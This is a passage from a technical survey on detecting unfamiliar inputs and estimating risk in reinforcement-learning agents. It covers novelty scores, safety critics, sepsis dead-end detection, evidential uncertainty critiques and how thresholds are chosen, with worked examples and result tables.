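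Neural density models scale better, but they often assign higher density to unfamiliar inputs than to their own training data. *Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out this problem. One reason for it is that the point of highest density need not be a typical point. With 100 independent standard normal coordinates, the density is highest at the centre, yet samples lie about 10 from the centre and almost never within 7 of it. If the coordinates were sensor readings, a fault that froze every sensor at its average value would therefore receive a higher density than any real recording. The Mahalanobis distance has the same weakness.

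### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder compresses its input to a few numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. The score is the difference between the input and the reconstruction, which should be small for inputs similar to the training data.

For the truck, the simplest autoencoder keeps one number, the position along the line where standardised gap and acceleration are equal. It reconstructs the dangerous pair $(-1.5, 1.5)$ as $(0,0)$, an error of 2.12, compared with a typical error of 0.32 on familiar data. But it reconstructs $(6,6)$ perfectly, although both values are six standard deviations above average. Larger autoencoders can also accurately reconstruct unfamiliar inputs that follow a pattern the network has learned to compress.

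A diffusion model learns to remove noise. DOSER, the offline method that Wang and colleagues propose, adds noise to an action and measures how well such a model recovers the original:

$$\mathcal{E}_a(s,a) = \lVert a - D_\theta(a+\sigma\epsilon,\ \sigma,\ s)\rVert$$

Here $\epsilon$ is random Gaussian noise, $\sigma$ is its scale and $D_\theta$ is the trained model, which also receives the state. The noise hides part of the action, and the model fills it in based on which actions were common in that state during training. DOSER flags an action if the error exceeds a chosen percentile of the errors on the training data. A second diffusion model scores states in the same way.

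Wang and colleagues compared this score, the diffusion error, with a five-model ensemble, dropout and a variational autoencoder, which learns a probabilistic compressed code. In their test task, an agent moves along a line from −10 to 10, taking steps of at most 1 towards the centre. They used two datasets of 500,000 near-optimal steps each, with random deviations of up to 0.05 in one and 0.5 in the other. On maps of every position and step, the diffusion error separated the recorded region from the rest. The ensemble and dropout often failed to do so, and the autoencoder performed better than they did but worse than the diffusion error. Wang and colleagues did not report error rates for these maps.

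One proposed explanation for the ensemble's misses is that it mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, but there may be a simpler one. If the next position is the current position plus the step, all five models could learn that rule from a narrow range of steps and apply it correctly outside that range. Their agreement would then be justified, and the ensemble would have failed only as a measure of distance from the training data.

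One test of DOSER added noise to the actions in 5,000 recorded state-action pairs from a robot-control benchmark. At a threshold that flagged 0.9% of the original pairs, DOSER flagged 58% of the altered actions with noise of scale 0.5, 97% with a scale of 1 and all of them with a scale of 5. The 58% is the most informative figure, because actions in these tasks normally range from −1 to 1 and noise of scale 5 mostly produces impossible actions. Scoring an action takes a single pass through the network, but each full experiment, including policy training, took about 30 hours on high-end graphics cards.

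### Dropout at run time

Designers normally use dropout only during training. If they leave it on afterwards, the variance of a network's output over repeated passes on the same input can serve as an uncertainty score.

Suppose dropout switches off each unit in the last layer with probability $p$. The units' contributions $c_i$ add up to the output, and the network divides the surviving contributions by $1-p$ to keep the average unchanged. The variance is then

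$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i c_i^2$$

With $p=0.1$, ten contributions of 1 give a variance of 1.11, and a hundred contributions of 0.1 give 0.11, although both outputs are 10. The formula does not include the number of training examples or their distance from the input. Training affects the contributions, so the variance may happen to rise in unfamiliar regions, but the method does not guarantee it. This fits the flaw Osband and colleagues found in dropout.

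### Copying a random network

Random network distillation (RND) turns novelty into a prediction problem. A network $g$ with fixed random weights assigns $K$ arbitrary numbers to every state-action pair, and a second network $f$ learns to copy them on the recorded pairs. The score is the copying error:

$$u(s,a) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big(f_i(s,a)-g_i(s,a)\big)^2$$

If $K=1$ and $g$ outputs 0.7 at a recorded pair, $f$ learns to output 0.7 and the error disappears. At a new pair, $g$ might output −0.4 and $f$ 0.5, a squared error of 0.81.

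Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues found in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2023) that, on recordings of a simulated walking robot, RND separated recorded actions from altered ones about as well as an ensemble of 25 Q-networks. An earlier study had judged RND too insensitive for this. The only difference they found in the earlier study's code was that its copying network had two fewer layers than the random one, so it may have been too small to match the random network even on familiar pairs. A copying network that is too large can also fail, by matching the random network on unfamiliar pairs.

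The way the random network combines state and action also matters. When it joined the two into one list, an agent trained to choose low-scoring actions could not find them, and sometimes moved further from the recorded actions. Letting the state rescale and shift the network's internal signals solved the problem. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2024) treats inconsistent scores as RND's main limitation and uses many random networks as targets to reduce the inconsistency.

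In theory, RND can replace an ensemble. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* that, for infinitely wide networks of the same design, half the RND score with $K$ outputs has the same distribution as the variance among $K+1$ separately trained networks. An RND network with 128 outputs would therefore match an ensemble of 129 networks. The standard deviation measured from an ensemble of that size is typically off by 6%, compared with 24% for ten networks.

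The proof requires the outputs to be independent even though they share hidden layers. This holds in the infinite-width limit because the hidden layers do not learn new features, but in finite networks they do. In the robot model that Singh tested, the five ensemble members shared a large network, and the spread of their predictions was far too small relative to their errors. A practical RND network is therefore probably equivalent to an ensemble with fewer members than the network has outputs.

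### One network for long-term uncertainty

RND scores only the current pair, so an action that is familiar itself but leads somewhere new gets a low score. Universal value-function uncertainties (UVU), a method from Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, extends the idea to later steps. It uses the fixed random network to invent a reward:

$$r_g = g(s,a) - \gamma\,g(s',a')$$

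where $a'$ is the action that the policy takes in the next state. By construction, $g$ is a correct set of Q-values for this reward. A second network $u$ learns Q-values from the invented reward and the recorded transitions, and the score is $(u-g)^2$.

Suppose action $a$ leads from $s_1$ to $s_2$, the discount factor is 0.9, and $g$ is 3 at the first pair. If the policy then takes a familiar action for which $g$ is 2, the invented reward is 3 − 1.8 = 1.2. The network $u$ learns the value 2 at $s_2$, so its value at $s_1$ is 1.2 + 1.8 = 3 and the error is zero. If the policy instead takes an unrecorded action at $s_2$, for which $g$ is −1 and $u$ is still at a random starting value of 5, the invented reward is 3 + 0.9 = 3.9 and $u$ at $s_1$ becomes 3.9 + 4.5 = 8.4. The score at $s_1$ is then (8.4 − 3)² ≈ 29, although the data contain that pair and RND would score it near zero.

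To test this, Zanger and colleagues used a grid world with four coloured doors. The recorded data came from a policy that performed expertly in most cases but systematically failed in some, such as doors on the north wall. At the start of each episode, the agent could reject the tasks with the highest uncertainty, then had to attempt one of the others.

| Basis for rejecting tasks | Average return, smallest grids | Average return, largest grids |
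|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5.50 | 3.39 |
| RND | 3.94 | 2.25 |
| RND with an added uncertainty prior | 10.41 | 5.64 |
| 3 Q-networks | 8.69 | 4.64 |
| 15 Q-networks | 10.50 | 6.09 |
| 35 Q-networks | 10.58 | 6.53 |
| UVU | 10.54 | 6.72 |

UVU matched the ensemble of 35 with far less computation. Plain RND did worse than random choice, because the data contained most combinations of grid and task, and the first step gave little indication of later trouble. The test closely resembles deciding whether to start a manoeuvre, but the only consequence of failure was lost reward. Using UVU also requires knowing which policy the agent will follow. Evidential networks, which output an uncertainty along with each prediction, are another single-network option.

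### Transitions that look wrong

Some faults can be detected only from the state that follows an action. In a LunarLander test, Mittag and colleagues shuffled some sensor readings over time, so that each kept its usual range but lost its connection to the others. The Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 0.60, or 0.62 with the action included. PEDM, which measures how far the observed next state is from the predictions of an ensemble of dynamics models, reached 0.93. Scores that need the next state can warn of changed conditions, but they are available too late to block the action.

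Their own score, ACTI, measures whether a transition looks as reversible as usual. One model, $q_f$, predicts the next state from the current state and action. Another, $q_r$, works backwards from the next state and the same action. ACTI takes the difference between their log-likelihoods and compares it with the mean and standard deviation at the same time step in normal runs:

$$i_t = \log q_f(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t) - \log q_r(s_t\mid s_{t+1},a_t), \qquad z_t = \frac{|i_t-\mu(t)|}{\sigma(t)}$$

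It then averages $z_t$ over the last 20 steps. The subtraction should cancel difficulty that affects both models, but it can also cancel a fault. Suppose $i_t$ normally averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Log-likelihoods of −12 forwards and −6 backwards give a $z_t$ of 13. Values of −12 and −12.5 give zero, even though both models assign the transition a very low probability.

The tests covered six simulated tasks, with four kinds of fault and ten separately trained policies per task.

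| Score | AUROC | Steps until first flag | Microseconds per transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density, state only | 0.715 | 47.2 | 38 |
| Mahalanobis, state only | 0.827 | 53.1 | 0.04 |
| Autoencoder, state only | 0.861 | 30.7 | 0.6 |
| Mahalanobis, state and action | 0.862 | 59.9 | 0.3 |
| Disagreement among dynamics models | 0.864 | 27.1 | 2.9 |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 12.5 | 222 |
| ACTI without actions | 0.949 | 17.5 | 1.7 |
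| ACTI | 0.958 | 11.1 | 1.7 |

A version of ACTI with only the forward model separated faults from normal steps as well as the full method and raised its first flag 2.2 steps earlier, so reversibility does not explain ACTI's success. Mittag and colleagues recommend this version over the full method. Averaging over 20 steps contributed much more than reversibility, raising AUROC by 0.040 at medium fault strength. Some faults remained difficult to detect. When LunarLander's observations arrived late, ACTI's AUROC was only about 0.68, because an old observation still looks plausible.

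DEEDEE, by Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, needs no neural network. For each state coordinate, it takes the last ten values and computes their mean and the similarity of the newest value to the others:

$$k = c\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{9}(x_{10}-x_i)^2\Big)$$

where $c$ and $\sigma$ are constants. The mean responds to lasting shifts and the similarity to sudden changes. An isolation forest, which measures how easily random cuts separate a point from the training data, scores these two numbers for each coordinate, and DEEDEE averages the results.

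Aljaafari and colleagues added time-correlated noise to Cartpole, a pole-balancing task, and Reacher, a two-joint arm. DEEDEE had a higher AUROC than PEDM in 23 of 24 cases, and a higher AUROC than DEXTER, a detector with 794 statistics per coordinate, in 16 of them. But when they made severe changes to Reacher's actions or applied an outside force to it, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.99 and DEEDEE 0.65 to 0.72. Training took about 2 seconds for DEEDEE, 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER.

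These accuracy figures may be too high, because they come from comparing steps after a fault with earlier steps in the same episode. Mittag and colleagues found that eight of their 15 detectors could separate late steps from early ones even in runs without a fault. DEEDEE also does not use actions and scores each coordinate separately, so it would miss the truck speeding up 20 metres behind another car.

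### When novelty is a useful warning

Novel actions can be better than familiar ones, especially if the recorded policy was mediocre, so a flag for novelty alone would stop beneficial actions as well as detrimental ones. DOSER therefore predicts the result of each novel action. It classes the action as beneficial if the predicted next state is familiar and at least as valuable as the state that the best familiar action would lead to, and as detrimental otherwise. Wang and colleagues found substantially more beneficial novel actions than detrimental ones on two of three datasets from a simulated running robot, and about equal numbers on the third.

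Treating the two kinds of novel action differently, instead of penalising them all, raised the average score over nine tasks from 91.6 to 93.2, a small gain. The classification relies on predicted rewards, so an action classified as beneficial is not necessarily safe. When the dynamics model was poorly trained, results were sometimes worse with the classification than without it.

Telling harmful novelty from harmless novelty requires predicting consequences, which may not be possible. If an operator has only recordings of successful runs, with no failures or penalties, a model cannot learn from them what failure looks like, but it can still learn what is normal. Even a model trained on failures is extrapolating when a sensor breaks or the road changes in a way its data never covered, and it may then underestimate the danger. In those cases a novelty score may be the only warning. Whether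 to act on it depends on the fallback. Handing control to a slower but reliable driver does little harm if the alarm is false, but braking hard on a busy highway can cause the accident that the flag was meant to prevent.

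## Estimating the danger itself, and how sure the estimate is

A safety critic is a learned function that estimates the chance of a future safety violation after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. Unlike a novelty score, it can flag familiar hazards without flagging state-action pairs that are new but harmless. But it has to be trained on examples of harm, and its estimates may be badly wrong in regions where it has none.

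### How a safety critic learns

Each recorded state has a label $c$, which is 1 for a violation such as a collision and 0 otherwise. The critic learns from these labels through a Bellman equation:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = c(s) + \big(1-c(s)\big)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s',a')\big]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action the policy takes there. The factor $1-c(s)$ ends the calculation at the first violation. If the risk discount factor $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ is 1, the result is the probability that a violation ever occurs.

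Suppose a truck drives towards a stationary car and hits it three steps later, and $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ is 0.9. The collision has a value of 1. Repeated updates give the state-action pair one step earlier a value of 0.9, the pair before that 0.81 and the first pair 0.73. If the car moved out of the way half the time after the first step, the first value would be 0.36.

The discount factor also limits how early a critic can flag a collision. At a threshold of 0.5, a critic with a factor of 0.9 flags an inevitable collision at most six steps ahead, and one with a factor of 0.99 flags it at most 68 steps ahead. Discounting also makes the score depend on both probability and delay. With a factor of 0.9, an inevitable collision ten steps away scores 0.35, the same as a 39% chance of a collision on the next step.

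In *Learning to be Safe* (2020), Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues trained such a critic where failures were tolerable, then used it to rule out risky actions while the agent learned a new task. They point out that the estimate depends on what the agent does next, so if some of the data come from an early, random policy, a cautious action can look dangerous because reckless ones followed it. They therefore trained the critic on runs in which the policy already obeyed the critic's threshold.

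*Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) compared this critic with the true safe region in a simple control task. The critic identified most of the region, but its accuracy depended heavily on the choice of threshold.

### Recovery RL

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses the safety critic to switch between two policies. The task policy is trained only to maximize reward. If the estimated risk of its proposed action exceeds a threshold, a recovery policy trained to lower that risk acts instead.

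The critic and the recovery policy first train on recordings that include violations. For the navigation tasks, the researchers collected these recordings by steering the agent towards the nearest obstacle. When the recovery policy replaces the task policy's proposed action, the task policy trains on the result as if its own proposal had caused it. Without this relabelling, the task policy kept proposing blocked actions and rarely completed its task.

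Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks and on a surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images. It achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method in simulation, and about 3 times as many on the robot. In a task where an arm had to remove one block without toppling others, 1,000 recorded transitions were enough for good results, but performance dropped significantly with fewer.

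In most tasks, the recovery policy was already active when a violation occurred. The critic had therefore usually flagged the danger, but either it did so too late or the recovery policy could not get the agent to safety. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging because the same flag could call a human supervisor, though that would help only if there were still time to act.

### Dead-ends in intensive care

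In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) studied dead-ends, which are states from which a patient will die whatever the treatment. In a rescue state, the right sequence of treatments guarantees recovery.

Their method learns two value functions without discounting. One receives a reward of −1 when a patient dies, and the other receives +1 when a patient recovers:

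$$Q_D(s,a) = -(\text{lowest achievable probability of death})$$
$$Q_R(s,a) = \text{highest achievable probability of recovery}$$

Both functions assume the best possible treatment from the next step on, whereas a safety critic assumes the agent follows a particular policy. A later mistake therefore does not lower the current treatment's value. In a dead-end, $Q_D$ is −1 for every treatment. Fatemi and colleagues also proved that a policy is suitably cautious if it never chooses a treatment with probability above $1+Q_D(s,a)$. For example, if a treatment has an 80% chance of leading to death or a dead-end, the policy may choose it at most 20% of the time.

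If every hospital stay ends in death or recovery, the exact value of $Q_R$ is $1+Q_D$, and $Q_R$ adds no information. But networks trained on limited records make errors, so the method trains a separate network for each function and uses $Q_R$ to confirm $Q_D$. A treatment gets a red flag if its $Q_D$ is at most −0.25 and its $Q_R$ is at most 0.75. Yellow flags use thresholds of −0.15 and 0.85, which give earlier warnings but more false alarms. To flag a state, the method applies the same thresholds to the median $Q_D$ and $Q_R$ over all treatments.

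Suppose five treatments have $Q_D$ values of −0.1, −0.2, −0.3, −0.4 and −0.6, and the $Q_R$ values match. The last three treatments get red flags. The median is −0.3, so the state gets a red flag too, even though the best treatment carries only a 10% risk of death. A red flag on a state therefore signals high risk but does not prove that the patient is beyond rescue. Fatemi and colleagues used the median rather than the best value because a single treatment's estimate could be far off.

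The researchers used records of 19,611 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, from the MIMIC-III intensive-care database. Of these patients, 1,881 died. The records covered 44 measurements, averaged over four-hour steps, and 25 combinations of fluid and blood-pressure drug doses. The results come from 2,942 patients held out of training.

Among patients who died, the method red-flagged more than 12% of treatments 24 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. At 48 hours, it identified 2.7% of these patients as being in dead-ends, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. False alarms were rare, but most deaths had no such early warning. Red flags that lasted more than eight hours were more informative, occurring in 32.6% of patients who died and 0.5% of survivors.

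The estimated values began to fall four to eight hours before the first flag, while doses of both drugs rose sharply. Treatments with better estimated values were available at the time. This doesn't show that the treatments caused the decline, since doctors give higher doses to patients who are getting worse. Fatemi and colleagues did not test the method on another hospital's data or ask clinicians to review its advice.

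### Flagging on the worst outcomes

The two value functions are averages over possible outcomes. Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced them with distributions and flagged on the worst part of each. Their score is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes:

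$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z) + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(Z-\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z),\,0\big)\big]$$

$Z$ is the return, and $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha$ is the cutoff for its worst fraction $\alpha$. The cautious truck at the intersection used $\alpha = 0.5$, so it trained on the average of the worse half of outcomes. CVaR is never higher than the ordinary average, so the same threshold flags states earlier. As before, both scores must cross their thresholds, and the median over treatments determines whether to flag a state.

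In this application the outcome is either death (−1) or survival (0). If the probability of death is $p$, the exact CVaR is $-\min(1, p/\alpha)$. With an $\alpha$ of 0.1 and a 5% risk of death, it is −0.5. An exact CVaR would therefore mostly rank patients in the same order as the probability of death, and lowering $\alpha$ would have much the same effect as moving the threshold.

In a test in a small grid world, the new method raised its flag three steps earlier on average than the old one. The new method used a threshold of −0.5 on CVaR with an $\alpha$ of 0.1, and the old one used a threshold of −0.15 on the average. With exact estimates, those thresholds would correspond to failure risks of 5% and 15%, so the new method's more sensitive threshold might explain some of the earlier warning.

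The intensive-care evaluation used hourly records of 6,188 sepsis patients, 836 of whom died, from the newer MIMIC-IV database. With fixed thresholds, the distributional method flagged patients about ten hours earlier on average than the original method. False alarms, meaning flags on patients who survived, also came earlier by a similar margin.

Comparing the methods over all thresholds avoids this problem. The AUROC, here the probability that a patient who died scores as higher-risk than one who survived, rose from 0.66 to 0.79. Killian and colleagues also tested the two changes they had made separately:

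| | Average outcome | Distribution of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| **No penalty** | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| **Penalty on treatments missing from the data** | 0.77 | 0.79 |

The penalty lowers the estimated value of treatments that doctors rarely or never gave in similar states. It achieved most of the improvement even without using the tail of the outcome distribution. Much of the original method's weakness may therefore have come from overestimating values where it had little data.

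### Two ways to allow for thin data

A critic that outputs only a single risk estimate doesn't show how much data supports that estimate. A figure of 5% could rest on 18 trials, 198 trials or extrapolation from different situations. Shithil and Liu tested a critic of this kind, modelled on that of Srinivasan and colleagues, under changed conditions. Its balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.66 when they changed the camera views and block positions in a simulated task. When they added unfamiliar objects and cables to the USB task, it fell from 0.70 to 0.58, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

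One remedy is an upper bound like those used in safe exploration, with $\mu$ as the predicted risk and $\sigma$ as its standard deviation:

$$\mu + k\sigma \ge \tau$$

The bound that Mitta and colleagues used is of this form, with $k$ about 4.4 at 95% confidence. The other remedy is the combined flag that Shithil and Liu tested, a two-part rule with separate thresholds:

$$\mu \ge \tau_{\text{risk}} \quad\text{or}\quad \sigma \ge \tau_{\text{unc}}$$

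Suppose the upper-bound rule uses $k=2$ and a limit of 0.5, and the two-part rule uses limits of 0.4 for risk and 0.15 for uncertainty. For four invented truck manoeuvres, the rules give these results:

| Manoeuvre | $\mu$ | $\sigma$ | Upper bound | Upper-bound rule | Two-part rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a car at a normal distance | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | Allow | Allow |
| Steer into a car alongside | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.99 | Flag | Flag |
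| Pull into a tight gap in fairly familiar traffic | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.55 | Flag | Allow |
| Pull out ahead of a car at an unfamiliar speed | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.48 | Allow | Flag |

In the last row, the low predicted risk offsets the high uncertainty under the upper-bound rule. That is hard to justify, because high uncertainty means the prediction itself is unreliable. But the two-part rule misses the tight manoeuvre, where risk and uncertainty are both moderate. The upper bound also needs a $\sigma$ of the right size, whereas the two-part rule can use any score that ranks uncertainty correctly, provided the designer sets a suitable threshold. The two-part rule also records which condition caused the flag.

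### Uncertainty about a collision with a pedestrian

Lütjens and colleagues, who add uncertainty to a movement's cost instead of raising a flag, gave their simulated vehicle a choice of 11 movements. Five networks each predict the collision probability 20 times with dropout, which gives 100 predictions per movement in about 32 milliseconds. The vehicle takes the movement with the lowest cost:

$$200\,\mathrm{Var}(P_{\text{coll}}) + 25\,\mathbb{E}[P_{\text{coll}}] + 2\,t_{\text{goal}}$$

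where $t_{\text{goal}}$ is the estimated time to the goal. Ignoring travel time, the tight gap in the table above would cost 2 + 8.75 = 10.75, and the manoeuvre ahead of the unfamiliar car would cost 8 + 2 = 10. The cost depends on the variance, so doubling the standard deviation quadruples the penalty.

Lütjens and colleagues chose to predict collisions directly because uncertainty about a Q-value would mix several objectives, such as reaching the goal quickly. They also thought a sudden switch to a safety controller would be uncomfortable and unpredictable for other road users. Penalizing uncertainty lets the vehicle steer away from uncertain regions before it needs an emergency response.

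They trained the vehicle with one cooperative pedestrian and then disturbed its observations. The table shows the variance added up over all movements.

| Test condition | Total variance |
|---|---|
| As in training | 0.36 |
| Noise in position and speed | 0.82 |
| Pedestrian's velocity hidden | 1.37 |
| 20% of observations missing | 1.93 |
| Pedestrian's position hidden | 2.41 |

The vehicle had fewer collisions than one without the variance term in three of the four disturbed conditions. When observations were missing, the two vehicles had similar numbers of collisions, although the variance was five times its normal level.

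The uncertainty did not rise significantly when the pedestrian stopped cooperating, even though this kind of danger had motivated the work. Lütjens and colleagues suggest that the pedestrian's behavior may resemble the networks' training data, since cooperative pedestrians also walk in straight lines when they are far away. They also suggest that dropout may underestimate uncertainty.

### Adding caution during training

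Uncertainty can also shape the critic as it learns. A conservative safety critic deliberately overestimates the cost of untried actions. According to Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2025), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, this can make costs look high almost everywhere, so the agent cannot tell a hazard from a place it merely hasn't visited. Their own critic adds more caution where it is more uncertain:

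$$u(s,a) = g^\top\Big(\sum_i g_i g_i^\top + \delta I\Big)^{-1} g$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the predicted cost, which describes how the prediction changes with each of the network's parameters. The sum covers a batch of recorded pairs, and $\delta$ is a small constant. If ten pairs in the batch have the same gradient as the new pair, $u$ is about 0.1. If none has a gradient in that direction, $u$ is very large. So $u$ is a kind of distance from the data, measured in the critic's gradients. The weight on caution is $\log(1+u)$, and it doubles if the predicted cost is above the batch average.

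The printed training loss seems to have a sign error, because minimising it would lower the predicted costs of untried actions, while the text describes raising them. The method then assigns the most uncertain state-action pairs the average cost of nearby recorded pairs. This adds no new evidence and is reasonable only if nearby pairs have similar costs.

The conference abstract *Safe But Not Sorry* (2026) reports that its agent committed about 40% fewer violations than an agent with no safety mechanism, on a task where a simulated car presses buttons among hazards. Its average cost per episode was 6.0, compared with 9.5 for the agent with no safety mechanism, but still above the budget of 5. Four other safety methods had lower costs on this task, but the new agent earned the highest reward. In ten test runs after training, it always completed the task, whereas an agent with an ordinary safety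 critic incurred no cost but succeeded only half the time.

The trained agent does not check its uncertainty before acting. If the predicted cost of an action is too high, it samples slightly different actions and takes the one with the lowest predicted cost. The agent would therefore accept an unfamiliar action whose predicted cost is wrongly low.

### SEVI's evidential critic

SEVI, the method of Shithil and Liu, uses the two-part rule before every action. Its critic outputs both a risk and an uncertainty from a single network, through a technique called evidential learning. The critic works as follows:

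1. It computes a target risk $y$ between 0 and 1 from the Bellman equation for safety critics.
2. It converts the target to log-odds, $z = \ln\frac{y}{1-y}$, after limiting $y$ to the range from 0.01 to 0.99.
3. For each state-action pair, the network outputs four numbers: $m$, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The first is the predicted log-odds, $\nu$ is the strength of evidence for it, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe the noise in the targets.
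4. The predicted risk is $1/(1+e^{-m})$, and the epistemic uncertainty is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{epi}} = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}$$

5. Training fits a Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavy tails, to the targets. It also adds a penalty proportional to $|z-m|(2\nu+\alpha)$, which is large when the network reports strong evidence for a wrong prediction.

SEVI runs two such critics and uses the higher of their risk estimates and the higher of their uncertainty estimates. For the USB task, it flags an action if the risk is at least 0.65 or the uncertainty is at least 0.45.

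Suppose $m$ is −1.39, $\alpha$ is 3 and $\beta$ is 2. The predicted risk is 20%. If $\nu$ is 10, the uncertainty is 2 / (10 × 2) = 0.1 and the robot may proceed. If $\nu$ is 1, the uncertainty is 1.0 and the recovery policy takes over, even though the predicted risk is still 20%.

The uncertainty applies to log-odds, so the same threshold corresponds to different amounts of uncertainty about the risk itself. SEVI would flag an action at the USB limit of 0.45 whether its predicted risk is 50% or 1.8%, even though one standard deviation covers roughly 34% to 66% in the first case and only 0.9% to 3.5% in the second.

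Shithil and Liu compared SEVI with several other ways of training the robot. The table gives the average number of unsafe events during training.

| Method | Block task | Nut task | USB task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERL, no safety mechanism | 270 | 450 | 56 |
| SAC, no safety mechanism | 298 | 467 | 49 |
| SAC with a penalty for violations | 281 | 410 | 37 |
| Single-estimate critic with recovery | 220 | 358 | 35 |
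| SEVI, flagging on risk only | 234 | 360 | 32 |
| SEVI | 154 | 310 | 15 |

Across three tasks, SEVI had 13.4% to 57.1% fewer unsafe events than "recovery-based safe RL", which here means only one method, the single-estimate critic. Both used the same recovery policy, so the comparison is fair. SEVI also had the highest final success rate on every task. On the USB task, it succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 68% for the single-estimate critic.

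Without the uncertainty condition, SEVI did slightly worse than the single-estimate critic on two of the three tasks. The benefit therefore came from flagging uncertain actions rather than from better estimates of risk. SEVI's critic still missed many hazards in unfamiliar conditions, identifying only 57% of unsafe runs in the modified USB task.

The experiments do not show that the uncertainty has to be evidential. In that modified task, an ensemble of five safety critics had a balanced accuracy of 0.64, compared with 0.74 for SEVI, but Shithil and Liu did not use the ensemble to control the robot during learning. They rejected ensembles partly because they are slow, although the ensemble took only about 8 milliseconds per decision and the USB robot acts every 100 milliseconds.

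### Objections to evidential uncertainty

Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* that these methods do not represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully. Their analysis includes the regression method that SEVI's critic relies on. One problem they raise is identifiability, since different model settings can fit the same data equally well.

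SEVI's equations illustrate this. The width of the fitted Student-t distribution depends on $\beta(1+\nu)/(\nu\alpha)$. With $\alpha=3$, the width is the same for $\nu=1$ and $\beta=2$ as for $\nu=10$ and $\beta=3.64$. Both settings fit any set of targets equally well, but their uncertainties are 1.0 and 0.18, on opposite sides of the USB threshold. Only the penalty distinguishes them, and it pushes the fit towards weaker evidence wherever errors persist. Errors persist where the network has little data, but also where outcomes are noisy, no matter how much data it has.

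In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) make a related objection, mostly about classification. They proved that many evidential methods train towards a distribution whose spread doesn't depend on the number of examples. Suppose an outcome is safe half the time, and the training settings give the data a weight of 10. The standard deviation of the estimated probability should then settle at about 14% and stay there, even after a million examples. A Beta distribution based on outcome counts would have a standard deviation of 1.6% after 1,000 examples. Shen and colleagues argue that evidential methods work as detectors of unfamiliar inputs, even though they measure uncertainty poorly.

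Shithil and Liu do not discuss these objections, but one of their experiments is relevant to them. They trained critics on 20, 100 and 200 recordings of the robot getting stuck in the same place, and the uncertainty there fell as the data increased. A measure of ignorance should fall in this way, but the drop could also have occurred because more data reduced the prediction errors. The experiment did not include a region with plenty of data and noisy outcomes.

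Jürgens and colleagues acknowledge that detecting unfamiliar inputs requires only relative scores, and Shithil and Liu set their thresholds on held-out runs. The measured drop in unsafe events therefore stands, but the objections make it doubtful that a threshold tuned on one task would suit a noisier one.

Shen and colleagues propose training several networks on resampled data, then training one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. This ties the uncertainty estimate back to the amount of data, but training takes more computation. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024) cites other proposed fixes for regression, including a new penalty term. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) cites both critiques and continues to develop the approach.

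## Choosing a threshold from percentiles, costs and budgets

Hoel and colleagues applied the percentile rule informally, setting their thresholds somewhat above the scores their trained agents usually produced in familiar traffic. A designer can also start from how harmful each kind of mistake is, or from how many interruptions a supervisor can handle. None of these rules comes with a formal guarantee, but conformal methods try to add one.

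### Percentiles and the length of an episode

The percentile rule needs only recordings of the agent under ordinary conditions. The designer collects the score at every step and places the threshold at, say, the 99th percentile, so that 1% of ordinary steps cause a false alarm. But an agent takes many steps. If steps were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in an ordinary episode of 500 steps would be

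$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 99.3\%$$

Reducing this to 5% would require a false-alarm rate of about one in 9,750 steps. The threshold for that rate is hard to estimate because 10,000 ordinary steps contain only about one score above it.

Real steps are not independent. In *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg and Mannor (2020) found that the rewards of an agent running the simulated HalfCheetah robot stayed correlated for hundreds of steps. Uncertainty scores probably behave similarly, since consecutive states are similar. Suppose false alarms come in bursts of ten steps. An episode still has five false alarms on average, which is half a burst. If bursts occur independently, about $1 - e^{-0.5} = 39\%$ of ordinary episodes contain at least one. If the scores in an episode were always all high or all low together, only 1% of ordinary episodes would contain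 false alarms. The same per-step rate can therefore produce very different numbers of interrupted episodes.

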